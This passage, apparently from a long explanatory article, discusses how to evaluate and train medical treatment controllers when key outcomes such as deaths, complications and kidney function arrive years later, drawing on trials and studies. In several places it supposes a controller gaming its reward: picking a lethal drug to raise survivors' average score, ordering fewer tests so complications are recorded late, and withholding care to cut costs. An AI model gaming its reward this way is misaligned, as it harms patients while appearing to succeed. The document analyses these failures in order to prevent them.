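Deaths need to be handled differently from missing records. A patient who moved abroad still has some level of kidney function after five years, but a patient who died in the second year does not. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, point out that researchers often misapply censoring weights to deaths, which in effect invents a result for a patient who could not have had one.

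Averaging only over survivors is no better. Suppose that after five years on one drug, 80 robust patients score 70 for kidney function and 20 frail patients score 20, for an average of 60. If another drug kills all the frail patients and leaves the others at 70, the average among survivors rises to 70, so a controller rewarded for that average would choose the lethal drug.

Park and colleagues propose judging a policy only on *always-survivors*, the patients who would live whichever treatments they received:

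V(π) = E[Y under policy π | always-survivor]

In the example, both drugs score 70, which removes the false benefit but also leaves out the 20 deaths. Nobody can observe who the always-survivors are, so the method estimates this from patients' characteristics, assuming that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The heart drugs in CAST would have violated that assumption. Park and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty for deaths, but designers would again have to choose its size.

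In simulations, the method made the right choice for 99.2 per cent of always-survivors, against 98.7 per cent for a standard method that treated deaths as censored, so the practical gain was small. QALYs and days at home avoid the undefined result by giving death a value, which is simpler and makes the judgement about how to value death explicit.

### Uneven testing and later care

A complication enters the record when a test finds it, which may be long after it begins. If two patients' kidneys start to fail on the same day, monthly tests will detect the problem after about two weeks on average, and yearly tests after about six months. Sicker patients usually have more tests, so their complications are recorded sooner after they begin. A controller that can order tests could earn more reward by ordering fewer, because complications would then be recorded later.

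*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared two versions of a program that selects people for diabetes testing, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on measured HbA1c. Each version selected 10 per cent of participants. The first found 32 per cent of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, and the second found 89 per cent. The second also selected far more non-white people without diabetes, and only about 3 per cent of the non-white participants it selected had the disease. For a controller, the safest remedy is to measure the outcome on the same schedule for everyone.

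Care by other people also affects late outcomes. A sepsis controller stops after three days, but survival at day 90 depends on ward nurses, rehabilitation and family doctors too. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) explains how to weight the records. The treatment weights stop when the prescribed treatment ends, while the censoring weights continue until the outcome is known. The estimate is for the controller's treatment followed by the care patients usually received, so it may not apply in a hospital with worse rehabilitation. Days at home depend especially on later care, because a patient who is ready to leave may wait weeks for a nursing-home place.

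### When cost stands in for need

Using the easiest outcome to record may be unfair to some patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

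The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and their predicted costs understated their need. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

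This program predicted costs but did not choose treatments. A controller rewarded for low costs could do more damage because it could increase its reward by withholding care from patients, and their records would then make them look even less needy.

The program was predicting the wrong thing, so more accurate predictions would not have solved the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the program had appeared well calibrated across racial groups in an initial evaluation based on cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because they had diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings for the same patients, as well as their bills.

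## Can new trials supply the missing long-term signal?

In a randomised trial, researchers choose which treatments to compare and assign them to patients at random. This avoids the confounding in past records, and the trial can include enough patients on the treatment a new policy would give. The dispute is over whether trials can be large and long enough to train or test a controller that makes many decisions.

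### Randomising patients more than once

An ordinary trial randomises each patient once, but a *sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial* (SMART) randomises patients again at later decisions, so it can compare whole policies. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* lists such decisions in cancer care: whether to start with one drug or a combination, whether to intensify treatment after an early scan, and whether to stop after a lasting response.

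A hypothetical trial enrolls 800 people with type 2 diabetes and starts half on drug A and half on drug B. After six months, patients whose glucose is under control stay on their drug, and the others are randomly assigned to a higher dose or a second drug. The trial therefore includes four policies, such as "start with A, and add a second drug if A fails".

Suppose A works for 200 of its 400 patients, and 100 of the other 200 get a second drug. Over five years, 180 of the 200 and 70 of the 100 avoid complications. That is 250 of the 300 patients who followed the policy, or 83 per cent. The figure is too high because it includes everyone for whom A worked but only half of those for whom it failed. Counting each of the 100 twice gives the right answer:

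(180 + 2 × 70) / (200 + 2 × 100) = 80 per cent

This is importance sampling again, but the researchers set the probabilities themselves and so know them exactly.

A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) suits treatments with two or three major decisions. When there are many decisions, as with an insulin pump, too few patients in the trial receive treatment that matches the controller's choices. Past records have the same problem.

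A *micro-randomised trial* can handle frequent decisions because it measures only their short-term effects. A phone randomly sends or withholds a prompt, perhaps hundreds of times for each participant, and researchers compare the hours after a prompt with the hours after no prompt. A hundred people with 140 decisions each provide 14,000 randomised decisions.

For a late outcome, however, those 100 people provide only 100 results, and they have all had similar treatment. If each of the 140 possible prompts has an even chance of being sent, about 95 per cent of participants will get between 58 and 82. Comparing people at the two ends of that range is little guide to the difference between getting all 140 and getting none.

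### How many patients a trial of deaths needs

For a trial that compares death rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from setting the trial's power, its chance of detecting the difference, at 80 per cent. If a new policy lowers mortality from 10 to 9 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0819) / 0.0001, or about 13,500.

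| Mortality falls from 10% to | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 8% | about 3,200 |
| 9% | about 13,500 |
| 9.5% | about 55,000 |

In the middle row, one comparison of two fixed policies needs 27,000 patients. A SMART needs more because fewer of its patients follow each policy. If the trial randomizes half its patients again to choose their second treatment, comparing two policies that start with different drugs takes about 1.5 times as many patients, or roughly 40,000.

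Training a controller on deaths would take even more patients than the trial of 27,000. That trial would show which policy is better on average, but a controller has to choose the better treatment for each kind of patient.

Numbers like these are large but achievable. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. Only two reported fewer deaths. Those two tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system, both of which alert staff to danger rather than choose doses.

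### Learned treatment on real patients

Trials of learned treatment have mostly measured short-term results. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an insulin controller developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. The controller is trained by testing doses on a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. Training also keeps its doses close to those that doctors gave.

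In a proof-of-concept trial, 16 patients received insulin on the controller's advice for five days, and doctors accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 200 milligrams per decilitre on the first day to 155 on the last, which met the trial's goal, and no patient had a severe episode of low blood glucose.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall the controller caused. Hospitals had admitted these patients to improve their glucose, and careful dosing by anyone would probably have helped. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar fall, from about 204 to 142, in 23 patients over a week. That system predicted doses from hospital records using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and did not use reinforcement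 learning.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) have since tested that second program in a randomised trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They assigned 149 hospital patients to five days of insulin dosing on the program's advice or dosing by senior specialists. Glucose was in range 76.4 per cent of the time with the program and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the program, which ruled out the 6-point loss the researchers had set as their limit. They had calculated that 142 patients would be enough, about one for every 190 patients in the mortality trial.

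This is good evidence that a learned program can match specialists on time in range for a few days, but not evidence about complications or reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews randomised trials of many designs and durations, but the main endpoints it describes are also glucose control and safety.

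The largest of these trials tested messages on a phone. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report on PEARL, which enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days. Participants received no messages, random messages, messages chosen from an initial survey, or messages chosen by a controller. The controller's reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours:

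r = (steps − usual steps) / usual steps

After one month, the controller's group had gained 218 more daily steps than the random group. In the second month, which the trial had chosen for its main analysis, the gap was 147 steps and could have been due to chance. The controller's group also gained 210 more daily steps than people who received no messages. That difference was statistically significant, but it was not among the four main comparisons the researchers had specified in advance. The final analysis included only 57 per cent of those enrolled, and people who kept wearing the device may differ from those who stopped.

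PEARL's planners estimated that they needed 1,392 people in each group to detect a difference of 200 steps. The trial was therefore large enough to detect that difference, but it could not have shown whether 200 extra steps prevent heart attacks.

### Oralytics and the cost of too many prompts

Oralytics is a phone app, paired with a sensor toothbrush, for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, a controller decides whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. Its designers assume that a prompt never makes the next brushing worse, so a reward for that brushing alone would favour prompting every time. But people who get too many prompts may start to ignore them.

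Ordinary reinforcement learning would capture this delayed effect through the value of the next state. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, expected too little data for that. They chose a contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, and put the delayed effect into the reward as a cost:

reward = brushing quality − C

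Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost C is zero if the controller sends no prompt. If it sends one, C has two parts:

- ξ₁, if the person has recently brushed well (average quality above 111) and received prompts more than half the time
- ξ₂, if the person has recently received prompts more than 80 per cent of the time

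"Recently" means the past 14 decisions, or one week, with more weight on the latest ones.

Suppose ξ₁ is 20 and ξ₂ is 40 (invented values). For someone who brushes well and has received prompts 60 per cent of the time, the penalty for another prompt is 20, so the controller should send it only if it is predicted to add more than 20 seconds of good brushing. At 85 per cent, both penalties apply, and the predicted gain has to be more than 60 seconds.

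In a full calculation, a prompt is worthwhile if the gain in brushing now exceeds the loss in brushing later. C is a rough stand-in for that later loss. This is a sensible way to make a simple program account for later effects, but the designers had to assume how large the loss is. They tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in a simulator based on earlier brushing data from people who had received no prompts, so the data contained no evidence of how quickly people tire of prompts.

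*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The controller made 140 decisions over 70 days for each of the 79 participants, and updated its policy every week using everyone's data. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), all the participants used Oralytics, so there was no comparison group without it. The team planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

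| Program | Design | Participants | Time per person | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller (2023) | One group | 16 | 5 days | Average glucose |
| Insulin program without reinforcement learning (2025) | Randomised | 149 | 5 days | Time in range |
| Oralytics | One group | 79 | 70 days | Brushing quality |
| PEARL | Randomised | 13,463 | 60 days | Daily steps |

All four measures are surrogates. The Oralytics reward accounts for later effects than the others do, but its penalty for prompts reflects effects over the following days and weeks, while tooth decay can take years.

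### Paying for the outcome in some patients

Following every patient for years is expensive, so a trial might measure the late outcome in only some of them. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, designed the Audited Surrogate Bandit for this purpose. For each patient, the program chooses a treatment and sees a surrogate free of charge. It then decides whether to pay for the primary outcome, meaning the one that matters, and its budget covers a fixed number of these measurements. The program learns from the corrected feedback

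Φ = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h)

Here h is the outcome predicted from the patient, the treatment and the surrogate, Y is the actual outcome, and ρ is the probability of measuring it. Q is 1 if the program measures the outcome and 0 otherwise. It is unrelated to the value function, which is also written Q.

For example, suppose 100 patients take a drug that lowers HbA1c but damages the kidneys. Judging by their HbA1c, 80 per cent should keep healthy kidneys, so h = 0.8, but only 60 per cent will. The program measures the outcome in a random fifth of the patients, so ρ = 0.2.

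| Patients | Number | Feedback for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Measured, kidneys healthy (Y = 1) | 12 | 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 21.6 |
| Measured, kidneys damaged (Y = 0) | 8 | 0.8 − 5 × 0.8 = −3.2 | −25.6 |
| All | 100 | | 60 |

The average is 0.6, which is the true rate, even though the prediction was wrong and the program measured only 20 patients. If a second drug keeps 70 per cent of patients healthy and the surrogate predicts this correctly, a controller rewarded for the surrogate would still choose the first drug, because the surrogate overestimates that drug's benefit. A controller rewarded using the corrected feedback would learn to choose the second drug.

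A poor surrogate makes the feedback noisy but doesn't bias it. In the example, the program would need about 5.7 times as many patients to estimate the first drug's success rate as precisely as a trial that measured everyone. Since the program measures a fifth of its patients, it would make slightly more measurements than that trial.

A good surrogate does save money. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicted a 95 per cent chance of healthy kidneys for 60 of the 100 patients and a 7.5 per cent chance for the other 40. The trial would then need only 1.9 times as many patients and about 40 per cent as many outcome measurements.

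The program also chooses whose outcomes to measure, favouring patients for whom the candidate policies recommend different treatments and those whose outcome is still uncertain once the surrogate is known. Even so, learning is slower when few outcomes are measured. Lee and Kosorok prove that in the worst case, the total loss compared with the best policy grows with √(T/B), where T is the number of patients and B the number measured. Measuring one patient in 25 can therefore make the loss about five times as large as if every patient were measured, ignoring logarithmic factors.

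Lee and Kosorok tested the method on synthetic data and on records of people watching videos, not on patients. In the video test, the free surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the primary outcome was the share of the video they watched. Using the surrogate to choose whom to measure gave the clearest advantage when the budget covered 4 to 8 per cent of outcomes.

The main obstacle to using this method for late outcomes in medicine is that it assumes the program receives each outcome it pays for before treating the next patient. No payment can reveal today whether someone's kidneys will work in ten years. The method fits outcomes that already exist but are expensive to detect, such as damage visible only on a scan. It also treats each decision as separate, so it does not cover a statin adviser whose choice at one visit affects the next.

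Lee and Kosorok also assume that measuring patients doesn't affect them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) drops that assumption in simulations of 42 users of an activity app. In these simulations, measuring users' commitment to being active can later lower that commitment. A program that learned when to measure did worse at first than one that never measured, but its reward later grew faster. Long questionnaires and repeated hospital visits could similarly make patients leave a trial.

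### Learning before the final result arrives

A controller can also start learning from partial results. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller for ADAPT, a trial that is due to begin in fall 2026. The trial plans to have 75 participants use the controller for 36 weeks, several times longer than PEARL or Oralytics. The controller will decide twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. The outcome is a weekly questionnaire about how participants feel about physical activity, so 12 decisions share one result.

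Participants sometimes receive only 3 of the 12 questions, or don't answer. The controller then estimates the full score by combining a prediction based on the previous week with any new evidence, including step counts. In a simplified example, the prediction is 60 and the estimate from the short questionnaire is 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. The combined estimate is 65, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the controller uses 65 as its reward. One version of the design also divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions according to what happened after each one, much as RUDDER does.

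The same idea could apply to a heart attack years away. Suppose a patient starts with an 80 per cent chance of going five years without one. If the yearly risk is constant, a patient who has had no heart attack after two years has about an 87 per cent chance of reaching five years without one. A controller could learn from that change three years before the final result.

A drug that causes harm only in the fourth year would look safe until then, so using partial results still requires forecasting, as the surrogate index does. The advantage of partial results is that the trial continues, and actual outcomes eventually replace the forecasts and reveal any errors, though too late to help patients treated in the meantime.

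### What technology companies have learned

Online companies have far more experience than hospitals in using short experiments to estimate long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months.

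Some findings favour short-term measures. Participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the two-week result would have led to the same decision as the two-month result. A simple early version of the target, such as this week's visits as a stand-in for visits over six months, was often hard to improve on.

The exceptions are more like the medical failures. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Researchers used a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, to check several ways of estimating long-term effects from ordinary records. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

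Participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn surrogates this way. The report concludes that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" when finding or checking surrogates.

This conclusion probably applies even more strongly to medicine. The platforms' "long term" is often only six months, and the early outcome they measure is often part of the long-term outcome, as it was for *The Boston Globe*. Hospitals also cannot run thousands of trials a year to find out which surrogates work.

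### Delay, changing treatments and consent

Critics object first that new trials take too long. A trial of ten-year outcomes that recruited patients for three years from 2027 would finish in about 2040. This objection is much weaker for sepsis, because survival at 90 days is known within months. The difficulty there is recruiting enough patients. For diabetes, researchers can save time by continuing to follow people from trials that have already ended, but they can then compare only the treatments those trials tested.

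Treatments will also change before a long trial ends. Gazi and colleagues note that digital health technology can change within a few years, and that the relationships between actions and rewards can change with it. A new drug could make both groups' treatment outdated. Developers are also unlikely to leave a controller unchanged for a decade, so the results might apply to a version that nobody uses anymore.

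A trial can fix its learning method in advance and still let the policy change. The Oralytics team did this, partly because US rules for publicly funded trials require researchers to register the intervention beforehand. But the final policy depends on who took part and in what order, so a second trial of the same method could produce a different policy.

Insulin pump trials may do better to randomise the slow decision, which is the glucose target. A trial could assign patients to a target of 110 or 125 milligrams per decilitre and let the pumps improve equally in both groups. Doctors will still need to choose a target in ten years, whichever pump is on sale, although the best target may shift as pumps get better at avoiding low glucose.

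The ethical objection is that doctors should randomise patients only when they don't know which treatment is better, but a controller that learns during a trial has to keep trying options that currently look worse. In ADAPT, each option has at least a 10 per cent chance of being selected whenever the controller is free to choose. That minimum is acceptable for a suggestion to take a walk, but not for an insulin dose that could cause dangerously low blood sugar. A trial of doses would have to randomise only within the range that doctors consider safe, so it could not find a better dose outside that range.

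Some trials reduce this problem by giving later patients whichever treatment has worked better so far, but this is largely impossible when outcomes take years to appear. If recruitment takes three years and the outcome takes ten, every patient has started treatment before the first ten-year result arrives. Investigators can still stop a trial when deaths rise, as they did in ACCORD, but by then some participants have been harmed.

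However, patients can face that risk without a trial. Sepsis patients who received the starch solution before its trial faced the same danger as the trial's starch group, but nobody had asked them to consent to an experiment, and their treatment produced no reliable comparison.
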